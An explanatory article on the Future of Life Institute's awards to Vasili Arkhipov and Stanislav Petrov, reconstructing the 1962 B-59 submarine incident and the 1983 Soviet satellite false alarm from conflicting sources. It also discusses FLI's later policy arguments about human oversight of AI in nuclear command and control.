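# The Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov: two nuclear near-misses and the lessons drawn from them

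## Why did the Future of Life Institute honour Arkhipov and Petrov?

The Future of Life Award is a $50,000 prize for people who did a great deal for humanity's future and received little recognition for it at the time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, gave the first award to Vasili Arkhipov in 2017 and the second to Stanislav Petrov in 2018. Both were Soviet officers who had died by then, and relatives accepted the prize for them. FLI credited Arkhipov with stopping the launch of a nuclear weapon from a submarine in October 1962, and Petrov with recognising in September 1983 that a report of an American missile attack was false.

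Such events are called near-misses because they could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. The term does not specify how close an event came, and people who agree that both events happened still argue about that.

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the prize. The institute now focuses mostly on AI, but it began by honouring two Cold War officers because its founders saw their cases as early examples of a problem that new technologies would make worse.

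### The two stories as FLI told them

Davey (2017), in *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored*, gave FLI's version of the submarine story. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, eleven US destroyers and an aircraft carrier had cornered the submarine B-59 in international waters and were dropping small depth charges to make it surface. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days, the temperature on board had passed 45°C, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know he had. Arkhipov, one of three officers who had to agree, refused and persuaded Savitsky not to fire. The submarine then surfaced and headed home.

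The second story involves an early-warning system, the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and alert commanders. *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (Tegmark, 2018) describes how the Soviet system reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983, the same month that Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. Petrov had minutes to judge the report. The satellite seemed to be working, so procedure favoured reporting an attack. But he thought the United States was unlikely to fire only five missiles, and he told his commanders it was a false alarm, though he could not yet know that. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had fooled the satellite.

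Witnesses and historians dispute parts of both accounts, including what Savitsky ordered and how much depended on Petrov's report.

### London, 2017, and New York, 2018

FLI held the first ceremony in London on 27 October 2017, 55 years to the day after the events on B-59. Tegmark, then FLI's president, presented the award to Arkhipov's daughter Elena and grandson Sergei. He called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history" and said that supporting the family was a form of thanks Arkhipov would have appreciated. Elena said her father "always thought that he did what he had to do" and never considered it heroism. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award* (2017), the family appeared on stage in Cambridge two days later with Tegmark and the centre's three founders, Martin Rees, Huw Price and Tallinn.

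Tallinn drew the lesson closest to FLI's own work. He said this century will probably bring technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov", who can represent humanity's interests during a crisis. Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. She saw Arkhipov's case as evidence of how close catastrophe had come and as a reason for every state to join the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

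The second ceremony took place at the Museum of Mathematics in New York on 26 September 2018, again on the anniversary. Petrov had died the year before, and his daughter, also called Elena, collected the award. She and her brother Dmitry first learned what their father had done in 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family. Dmitry missed the ceremony because the US embassy delayed his visa. Tegmark said in his speech that the delay showed how frosty relations between the US and Russia had become, and that frosty relations raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

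Petrov used to say "I was just doing my job." Tegmark disagreed, writing that Petrov had gone well beyond it. Former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon also credited Petrov, saying in remarks FLI published with the award that war might have started by accident in 1983 without his "wise decisions".

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London who had just published a book about algorithms, took part in the ceremony. She said that as algorithms replace more human decisions, it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop. She did not argue that people always judge better than machines. A human in the loop must approve what an automated system proposes. In Petrov's case, the system indicated that an attack was under way, and he declined to report it to his commanders as real.

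Fihn contributed a statement for Petrov's award too. She said Petrov had faced "a choice that no person should have to make", and that humanity could not go on relying on "luck and heroes" while nine states held 15,000 nuclear weapons. She wanted those states to ban and eliminate them. Her disagreement with Tallinn need not involve any fact about the two officers. Tallinn wanted more people like them, while Fihn thought the problem was needing such people at all. Fry's lesson is somewhere between theirs, since it is about how to arrange the people around the existing weapons and warning systems.

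### FLI's choice of words

Besides the two announcements, FLI retold the stories in an April 2019 press release, which Harvard's Belfer Center posted as *Matthew Meselson Receives Future of Life Award for Work to Ban Bioweapons*; in a later call for nominations, *Future Of Life Award*; and in its list of winners, *Future of Life Award*. The wording varies a good deal across these accounts.

| FLI text | On Arkhipov | On Petrov |
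|---|---|---|
| Davey, October 2017 | "single-handedly prevented nuclear war"; "power of veto" | |
| Tegmark, September 2018 | "singlehandedly prevented a nuclear attack on the US" | "helped avert an all-out nuclear exchange" |
| Belfer Center, April 2019 | "single-handedly preventing a Soviet nuclear attack against the US" | "preventing a false-alarm nuclear war" |
| Future of Life Institute, call for nominations | "may have prevented all-out nuclear war"; "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" | the same words, for both men |
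| Future of Life Institute, list of winners | "prevented a nuclear strike" | "may have prevented a nuclear strike" |

Davey described Arkhipov's part in three ways that do not quite match. If Arkhipov had a "power of veto", he could have stopped the launch whatever the captain thought. A rule that three officers must agree has nearly the same effect, since any one of them can refuse, but it makes the rule as much of a safeguard as the man. In the closing lines, Arkhipov "eventually convinced" Savitsky that the depth charges were signals. If so, the captain's willingness to listen also mattered, and "single-handedly" is too strong. A reader could conclude that formal checks on a captain's authority are valuable, or that one calm colleague is. The later phrase "attack on the US" is also an exaggeration, because in the 2017 version Savitsky meant to fire at the ships above him.

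"Helped avert" is a smaller claim, and it fits what FLI reported about Petrov, because he advised his commanders and someone above him would still have had to order a launch. The 2018 text is inconsistent, though, about how he made his decision. Tegmark first wrote that Petrov chose to "ignore algorithms" and follow his "gut instinct", but later wrote that he acted only "partly on gut instinct" and partly on an inference about American strategy, that the United States was unlikely to fire just five missiles. In this later account, Petrov weighed the computer's report against other things he knew, which is less dramatic than ignoring it and probably easier to teach.

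FLI's call for nominations also attributed instinct to Arkhipov, saying that both men prevented nuclear war "by trusting their gut instincts". The 2017 account doesn't support this for Arkhipov, who stayed calm and worked out what the depth charges meant. The differences in FLI's wording look more like loose drafting than a change of mind, since "may have prevented" and "prevented" appear on the same page.

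### What the prize is for, and who won it later

FLI explained the award's purpose most fully in the Belfer Center release of 2019. It said the prize should "help establish a meme", an idea that spreads from person to person. The idea is that when someone does future generations a great favour, those generations will eventually show their appreciation by rewarding the person or, if the person has died, those close to them.

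The award is meant to give people an incentive to prevent disasters. Those who do are seldom thanked much, partly because nothing visible happens and partly because many of the people they protect are not yet born. If people expected to be thanked later, even if only through their children, a few more might take a risk now. By this reasoning, the payment to the families creates the incentive. Arkhipov and Petrov are not evidence that this works, because they acted without expecting such a prize. They were the first people FLI rewarded in this way, and any effect has to come through others who hear about it.

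Under its 2019 criteria, the Future of Life Institute gave the award for a heroic act that greatly benefited humankind, was "done despite personal risk" and went unrewarded at the time. Arkhipov and Petrov fitted these criteria closely. The institute now uses looser criteria, which require that a person "helped make today dramatically better than it might otherwise have been" without much recognition. Anyone can nominate a candidate, and a successful nominator receives $3,000.

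Later winners fit the looser test better. In 2019 FLI honoured Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had written papers for the Nixon administration and campaigned for the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege followed in 2020 for their part in eradicating smallpox, and the 2021 award went to three people who had worked to protect the ozone layer. Carl Sagan and seven others were honoured in 2022 for developing and publicising the science of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause. In 2023 FLI honoured five film-makers behind *WarGames* and *The Day After*. The 2024 award went to James Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro, whose work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), laid the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety.

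These people changed treaties, research fields or public opinion, often over many years and with many colleagues, and FLI did not choose any of them for a decision made in a few minutes. Their work is closer to Fihn's idea of safety than to a lone officer saying no. FLI also used the award to make a case about AI. At Meselson's award, Tegmark praised him for drawing a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of biology, and called this an inspiration for people who want a similar line for AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

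The Future of Life Award appears to have had no winner in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, the list of awards on the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017) page ended with 2024, and FLI's newsletter summaries up to early December 2026 mention no new award. In October, however, FLI's *Communications* page still described the award as yearly. The AI Impact Awards, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented in May at a gala held with FLI, are a different prize.

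### Petrov in FLI's work on AI and nuclear weapons

The day after the New York ceremony, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode, *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018). It began with Petrov and discussed whether a future officer in his position would be more likely to trust the warning system as such systems become more accurate and harder to understand.

One guest, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, explained that the computer had only detected some flashes and classified them as launches, while Petrov also knew that Oko, the Soviet satellite system, was new and might be faulty, and that an American first strike ought to be overwhelming. A computer in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". But Scharre also gave an example of how limited human control can become even with a human in the loop. By some accounts, which others contest, the Soviet Union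 deployed a semi-automated system called Perimeter that could leave the decision to retaliate to one officer in a bunker if the leadership in Moscow had died. The other guest, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, focused on organisations rather than the technology. He said that organisations choose how to use automation, and that their choices differ with their procedures, history and priorities.

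By 2023 FLI's main worry was an officer who, unlike Petrov, trusts the machine. In the backstory to its short fictional film *Artificial Escalation*, set in 2032, American and Chinese commanders rely on AI systems for advice during a crisis over Taiwan. The American system recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest US alert level, although its training has barely prepared it for such a situation. A human operator passes the advice on, and the commanders accept it with "surprisingly little pushback", as if it were an order. The accompanying op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) concluded that "simply having a human in the loop is not enough", because people may willingly give up control while believing they still have it.

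Chaudhry and Klein (2023), of FLI's policy staff, made the same argument more plainly in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. They took "humans in the loop" to mean that a human authority makes the final decision, and doubted that this would help much, because people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system that reported an enemy launch, whether or not the report was true. They pointed to over-trust of machines in other fields, citing a BBC News article, so their claim about nuclear officers is an extrapolation. They did not mention Petrov, the best-known officer to doubt such a report.

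They and their colleagues proposed much more than having a person make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's literature review, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), treated human control as necessary but insufficient. One option it listed was a rule that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information. FLI also funded a roundtable in February 2025 that led to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). That same month, FLI and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, published a brief, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The brief lists false alarms first among the risks. Among other measures, it proposes a second source to compare with any AI that helps detect threats, and an air gap (no network connection)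 between the launch command and the early-warning system.

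## What happened on the submarine B-59, and what did Arkhipov do?

Arkhipov sailed on B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula in the Arctic on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet navy planned to open a base. Each carried 21 ordinary torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo, according to *About participation of submarines*, a report by USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters from around December 1962. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a National Security Archive collection edited by Burr and Blanton (2002), puts the yield of the nuclear warhead at 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

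The boats were suited to cold northern seas and had no air conditioning. Near Cuba the temperature at some posts reached 50 to 60°C, and men fainted from the heat. Each man got 250 grams of water a day, and the Northern Fleet's staff recorded that the entire crew of every boat had infected rashes.

Contact with Moscow was poor too. Drent (2003) explained in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that a boat had to rise to periscope depth and put up an antenna at four in the afternoon local time, in full daylight, to receive the daily broadcast. The Northern Fleet's staff blamed American jamming for delays of up to a day in receiving orders. Arkhipov (1997) recalled in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the crews pieced together the news from American public radio. They knew that the situation was tense, but learned only when they got home how close to war it had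 been.

To prevent a misunderstanding, the US Navy issued a notice on 24 October that its forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" over a submerged submarine, which should then surface and head east. The signals were practice depth charges, each about the size of a hand grenade. The State Department passed the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the National Security Archive (2012) reported that the Soviet captains who were interviewed said they never received it. Savitsky died before anyone could ask him. Drent wrote that B-59 did have the procedures. The source was apparently *October Fury* (2002) by Peter Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain who invented much of the book's dialogue.

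Knowing the procedure might not have helped much. American aircraft also dropped explosives to locate submarines by echo, and Northern Fleet Headquarters thought it impossible to tell those blasts from real depth bombs. John Peterson, a US officer who helped hunt B-59, acknowledged in 2002 that the signals might have sounded very different to the submarine's crew.

### Under water: Orlov's account

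The American side of the encounter is fairly clear because the ships kept logs, which Drent used to reconstruct it. A patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on the surface south-west of Bermuda at dusk on 25 October, and a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* began to close in. Aircraft found the submarine again early on 27 October and followed it through the day, later joined by helicopters and three destroyers. The Americans dropped explosive charges to make it surface. It came up after dark that evening with its batteries almost empty.

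The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old officer who led a radio-interception team on board. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi first published the story in a newspaper in 1995, then printed Orlov's recollections in a book, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In the English translation, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Orlov compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours, a stronger blast convinced the men that the end had come. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that war might already have started above them and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all".

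According to Orlov, Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath" and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov did not report what Arkhipov said, or any disagreement between him and Savitsky. He described an order to prepare the weapon, but not an order to fire it.

Arkhipov's part grew during 2002 as other people retold this account. In July, Isachenkov (2002) summarised Mozgovoi's book for the Associated Press in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*. He did not mention Arkhipov and wrote that Savitsky controlled his own anger. In October, when veterans and historians met in Havana for the crisis's fortieth anniversary, Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, offered reporters a "sound bite": "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". According to the Lawrence Journal-World report that quoted him, *Papers*, Arkhipov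 told Savitsky that the conditions for firing, a ruptured hull, did not exist. This detail is not in the recollections that Mozgovoi printed, though Orlov may have added it when he spoke in Havana.

### On the surface: Ketov, Arkhipov and two more officers

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, placed the crisis later, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. He gave his account to Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, in July 2012. In the Archive's retelling (2022), Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed to the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch when the submarine is surfaced. American ships and aircraft surrounded them. Savitsky thought that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then tried to go below, but a signalling officer and his equipment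 were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov also wrote about the incident. Sherwin quoted him in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* as crediting "mere chance", a delay in diving and Arkhipov's prudence. But Ketov was on a different submarine and must have learned this from other people.

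Arkhipov was on the conning tower, and his only known public statement about that night is a talk he gave in Moscow in October 1997. He said that low-flying aircraft passed over B-59 twelve times and fired more than 300 shells. On the first pass, the aircraft's crew switched on searchlights a few seconds before opening fire, which blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine, and the later passes worried the men less.

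Arkhipov then said that Savitsky might instead have ordered an emergency dive on instinct. Once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or beside it. "That is war", he said. He did not say that Savitsky gave such an order, that anyone prepared the nuclear torpedo, or that he himself calmed anyone.

The National Security Archive treats the talk as implicitly confirming the nuclear story. This is reasonable, since Arkhipov raised the question of why B-59 had not used its weapons and chose this moment to answer it. But in Ketov's account Savitsky ordered the dive, which Arkhipov mentioned only as a possibility. Ketov was also at the 1997 conference and may have taken part of his account from the talk, so the resemblance between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the men had never met.

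Two other men on board, Anatoly Leonenko of the torpedo section and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, left recollections that seem to connect Orlov's story with Ketov's. The historian Serhii Plokhy used them in his book *Nuclear Folly*. According to a summary in Peace News, a British pacifist paper, both men remembered Savitsky ordering the nuclear torpedo readied under water and then changing his mind. He gave a second order on the surface, after an aircraft fired tracer bullets near the submarine and dropped flares for its cameras, and rushed below to prepare an attack. The signals officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which left Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see the destroyer *Cony* signalling an apology. Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations. Gary Slaughter, the young American officer who sent the signal on his captain's orders, also remembered the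 incident.

Plokhy's short versions differ slightly. In *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, he wrote that Arkhipov saw the Americans signalling an apology. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, he wrote that the flares themselves were the apology. The second version makes little sense because the flares had caused the alarm, so Slaughter's signal is the better explanation.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky gave the order | What stopped it |
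|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | Under water | Savitsky mastered his anger and consulted two officers |
| Ketov, as retold by the National Security Archive | On another submarine | On the surface | The blocked stairway; Arkhipov called him back |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | He mentioned no nuclear order | Savitsky recovered his sight and saw that the aircraft was firing past the boat |
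| Leonenko and Mikhailov, as retold by Peace News | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | Under water, then again on the surface | A change of mind; later the blocked stairway, the apology and Arkhipov |

### Did Savitsky really give the order?

When Burr and Blanton published Orlov's account in 2002, they noted that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. Ten years later Ketov, one of those commanders, said that he had. The National Security Archive attributes the change to secrecy, saying the commanders had tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. They had reason to, since it made a colleague look as if he had lost control of himself and nearly of a nuclear weapon. But the story was famous by 2012, and it may have influenced Ketov's memory. Leonenko and Mikhailov also came forward after Orlov, so it may have influenced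 theirs too.

Arkhipov's response to the 1995 newspaper article gives some support to Orlov's account. He called the article's purpose vile and thought it was part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He did not call the story false, although he had an obvious opportunity to do so before an audience of fellow officers.

The reports from 1962 do not establish whether Savitsky gave a nuclear order. The commanders drafted one in December, before a debriefing in Moscow, and the Archive believes that Arkhipov probably wrote it. Neither that report nor the Northern Fleet report mentions a nuclear order. The officers may have left it out to protect Savitsky, or he may never have given it.

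Three men on board remembered an order to prepare the torpedo, given while the submarine was submerged, so it is more likely than not that Savitsky gave one. The order on the surface is less certain. Ketov said it never reached the torpedo officer, but Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's book, reports that Leonenko passed on an order to "prepare the equipment for firing" and that Savitsky later had the torpedo doors closed. Arkhipov, who was on the conning tower, could have settled the question but chose not to.

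Sources disagree even about the gunfire that supposedly alarmed Savitsky. Within weeks of the event, Northern Fleet Headquarters reported about 300 shots, so the men did not invent the story in old age. But Drent did not find it credible that Tracker aircraft had fired machine guns, because they carried none, and their crews reported no rocket fire. The logs do record aircraft illuminating the submarine. Sherwin, who had served in an American anti-submarine squadron, found it easy to believe that a frustrated crew had opened fire. Plokhy writes that a different type of aircraft, a Neptune, did the shooting. Slaughter remembered blinding flashes from the devices the Neptune dropped for photography, and men whose eyes already hurt could perhaps have mistaken some of these for gunfire.

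### Could the captain have fired on his own authority?

The sources give incompatible rules for using the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive reported that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. According to Isachenkov's summary, Mozgovoi wrote that only a direct order from the Soviet defence minister could authorise it. In Huchthausen's book, admirals tell the captains that they may fire if attacked, but one captain later opens written instructions that match Mozgovoi's version. Drent found Huchthausen less credible on this because the admirals' words are imagined dialogue.

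The written rule that Arkhipov quoted in 1997 covered conventional weapons, which a captain could use on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or if his submarine came under armed attack. Arkhipov therefore thought the question was whether gunfire from an aircraft counted as an attack. If Savitsky had similar permission for the nuclear torpedo, his interpretation of the explosions could have justified firing it. If he needed the defence minister's order, he was about to break the rules, and the officer in charge of the weapon had grounds to refuse.

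Huchthausen described such a refusal on B-130, another of the four boats. According to Burr and Blanton, the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his men to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping practice charges. The special weapons officer warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it "because we would go up with it if we did". He had given the order to impress the political officer. If this account is accurate, a captain could order a nuclear torpedo prepared without intending to fire it, and the same could be true of Savitsky's order under water. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, nevertheless concluded that conditions at sea might have led commanders, more than once, to consider using nuclear weapons.

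### The vote, the veto and "single-handedly"

In the popular version, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted no. FLI's phrase "power of veto" reflects this version. But Orlov described a consultation, Ketov described Arkhipov calling his colleague back, and Arkhipov described neither. Arms Control Wonk repeated that the three officers had agreed to vote, but added that "Plokhy does not confirm the vote". The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) gave a variant in which the captain and the political officer were both in favour, which would normally have been enough, and a third officer's agreement was needed only because Arkhipov was aboard B-59.

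Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order, so the idea of joint consent is more than a popular embellishment. There may have been such a rule or an informal agreement on board, but a need for consent would not show that the men held a vote, much less that Maslennikov voted to fire.

Arkhipov's rank does not explain a veto either. He was chief of staff of the brigade to which the four submarines belonged. Vasili Agafonov commanded the brigade, so Peace News was wrong to call Arkhipov commander of the flotilla. Plokhy's description of him as Savitsky's superior is doubtful, because Northern Fleet Headquarters listed the two men at the same rank. Drent wrote that they were sharing command. Whatever the formal rule was, Savitsky would have found it hard to ignore a senior colleague from the brigade's staff.

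None of these accounts has Arkhipov preventing the launch "single-handedly". Orlov gave Savitsky most of the credit for controlling himself. Arkhipov matters much more in Ketov's version, but so does the man stuck on the stairway, and Savitsky listened when Arkhipov called. Plokhy's story adds an American captain who decided to apologise and an ensign who sent the message. Sherwin, who put great weight on luck, claimed that in every version the torpedo would have been fired without Arkhipov. This is true of Ketov's version at most. Orlov's leaves open whether Savitsky would have calmed down anyway.

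Orlov told Savranskaya in an October 2002 interview that he feared an accident, with exhausted men handling failing machinery, more than a deliberate launch. Burr and Blanton reported that Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who had written a major study of naval operations during the crisis, also considered an accidental torpedo launch more likely than an intentional one. Bouchard pointed out that both navies had launched torpedoes by mistake in later years. Arkhipov's calm would have done little to prevent such an accident.

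### Documents, memories and closed files

Records from 1962 show that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, that American forces dropped explosive charges around it, and that it surfaced under searchlights on the evening of 27 October. They also support the veterans' accounts of the heat and bad radio contact. No known document from that year mentions Savitsky's order or Arkhipov's response. The only evidence for these is the veterans' recollections, which they made public more than thirty years later.

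Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), complained that the veterans' memories are one-sided and not based on documents. He also complained that Russian navy officials had spoken at many conferences without providing any significant, reliable information. In 2022 the National Security Archive was still waiting for Russia to declassify its records of Operation Kama, the navy's name for the submarine deployment. Arkhipov was the main speaker at the debriefing in Moscow in January 1963. A full record of that meeting, if one exists, might show whether he told his superiors more than he told the public.

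## What happened in the 1983 false alarm, and what did Petrov decide?

Arkhipov spoke publicly about B-59 only once, but Petrov gave many interviews, and researchers can still check the physics of the false alarm. However, documents about it are as scarce as those about B-59. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, pointed out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that most of the evidence about Soviet false alarms comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is also the most detailed critic of the claim that Petrov saved the world.

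### How Oko detected launches, and how sunlight fooled it

Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning. The Oko satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how each satellite followed a long elliptical orbit, between 1,200 km and about 32,000 km above the earth. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the earth.

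A missile seen from this angle soon rises above the earth's edge and shows up against black space. The angle also reduces glare. Forden and his co-authors believed that Oko's detectors picked up only a narrow band of infrared light, in which the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust shine brightly. The same gases in cold air absorb sunlight in that band, so most reflections from clouds or the ground fade on their long path through the atmosphere. The air also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 km, which delayed detection by a minute or so.

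The satellites sent their data to a command centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, where a computer analysed it to detect launches. Operators could also look at the sensor images. The Soviet military had formally accepted the system in December 1982, and seven satellites were working by September 1983.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay directly between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Malmstrom, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, reflected concentrated sunlight into the satellite's sensors. As more clouds began to reflect sunlight, the computer reported more launches.

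They calculated the alignment but had to guess at the clouds. Their explanation fits a 1993 account by Yuri Votintsev, a retired colonel general, in a Russian military history journal. According to Podvig's summary, an investigating commission found that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union appears to have assigned a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not blind both satellites at once.

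### The night of 26 September

Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for some time. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018). The resulting intelligence effort, Operation RYaN, searched Western countries for signs of an attack. By 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Andropov believed the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

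The Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down on 1 September had strayed into their airspace because of an error made on autopilot. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft nearby and confused the two. A fighter pilot reported that the plane had flashing lights, but this did not alarm the controllers on the ground, and he then received an order to fire. Soviet officers had therefore acted on a mistaken identification less than four weeks before Petrov's shift.

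Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer, was on duty that night in place of a sick colleague. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability at the highest level. The system then showed four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

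Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, and he told the Sun Journal that one would have to be "completely crazy" to attack with so few. According to Chatham House, he also knew the new system had flaws because he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The operators watching the satellite picture saw no missiles, although his instructions gave priority to the computer's reading. He also found the alert suspiciously strong, because he doubted that a target could pass all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks in those conditions.

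Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons. But Petrov decided within about five minutes, and ground radars could not have detected missiles from Montana that early, so the lack of confirmation was almost no evidence of a false alarm. The blank satellite picture was stronger evidence, if the operators had a clear view. Podvig writes that they looked and could not confirm a launch, while Chatham House says that bad weather prevented a visual check. Chatham House also says that other Oko satellites matched the first warning, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on the exact position of one satellite.

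### Was it gut instinct?

FLI's "gut instinct" is a fair description of how the decision felt to Petrov. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999, in an interview quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. A small calculation shows why the decision was also reasonable.

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on that night was 1 in 100,000, and that a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of looking like five missiles. Suppose also that the chance of a false alarm of this kind was 1 in 1,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives:

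P(attack, given the warning) = (1/100,000 × 1/100) ÷ (1/100,000 × 1/100 + 99,999/100,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000

In ten million such nights, there would be one real attack that looked like this and about 10,000 false alarms. The warning makes an attack ten times more likely than before, but a false alarm is still far more likely.

The tension of that month matters less than how far one trusts Oko. If the tension raised the chance of an attack a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the warning was real would still be only about 1 in 100. But someone who believed that Oko produced such a false alarm on only one night in ten million would, with the original figures, conclude that the warning was as likely to be true as false. Repeated computer checks should not have raised trust in Oko much, since they all used data from the same satellites.

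Petrov's stated reasons closely match the three numbers: a sudden attack was unlikely, an attack with five missiles was even less likely, and the system was unreliable. He did not calculate anything, and he may have organized his reasons better in the years before he told the story. He also told the BBC that he thought the odds had been 50-50. With the other two figures unchanged, that would require a 1 in 11 chance of an American attack that night. He probably meant that he was very unsure. If he meant it literally, his decision depended more on which mistake he was willing to risk than on judging the warning false.

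### What he told his commanders

In some accounts, Petrov kept the warning to himself. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says he decided "not to alert his superiors", and Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". The BBC's article first says he decided not to report the launches, but then describes him calling the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction.

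The second version is almost certainly right. Petrov told the Sun Journal that he called his superiors and reported a false alarm, and Podvig and FLI agree. He did not tell them that an attack was under way. Shortening this to "he did not report it" wrongly implies that he hid information from his superiors, when he gave them an honest assessment.

Petrov's superiors might have learned of the warning even if he had kept quiet. According to Peace Magazine's account of the Hoffman interview, an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. Podvig thinks this is what happened. Forden and colleagues considered it possible, partly because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, states instead that the false data reached the early-warning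 system's own command post but produced no warning to the command points above it. If the automatic alert did go out, Petrov's superiors already had a warning and needed someone to tell them it was wrong, so his call did more than avoid alarming them.

He waited 23 minutes before he could be sure.

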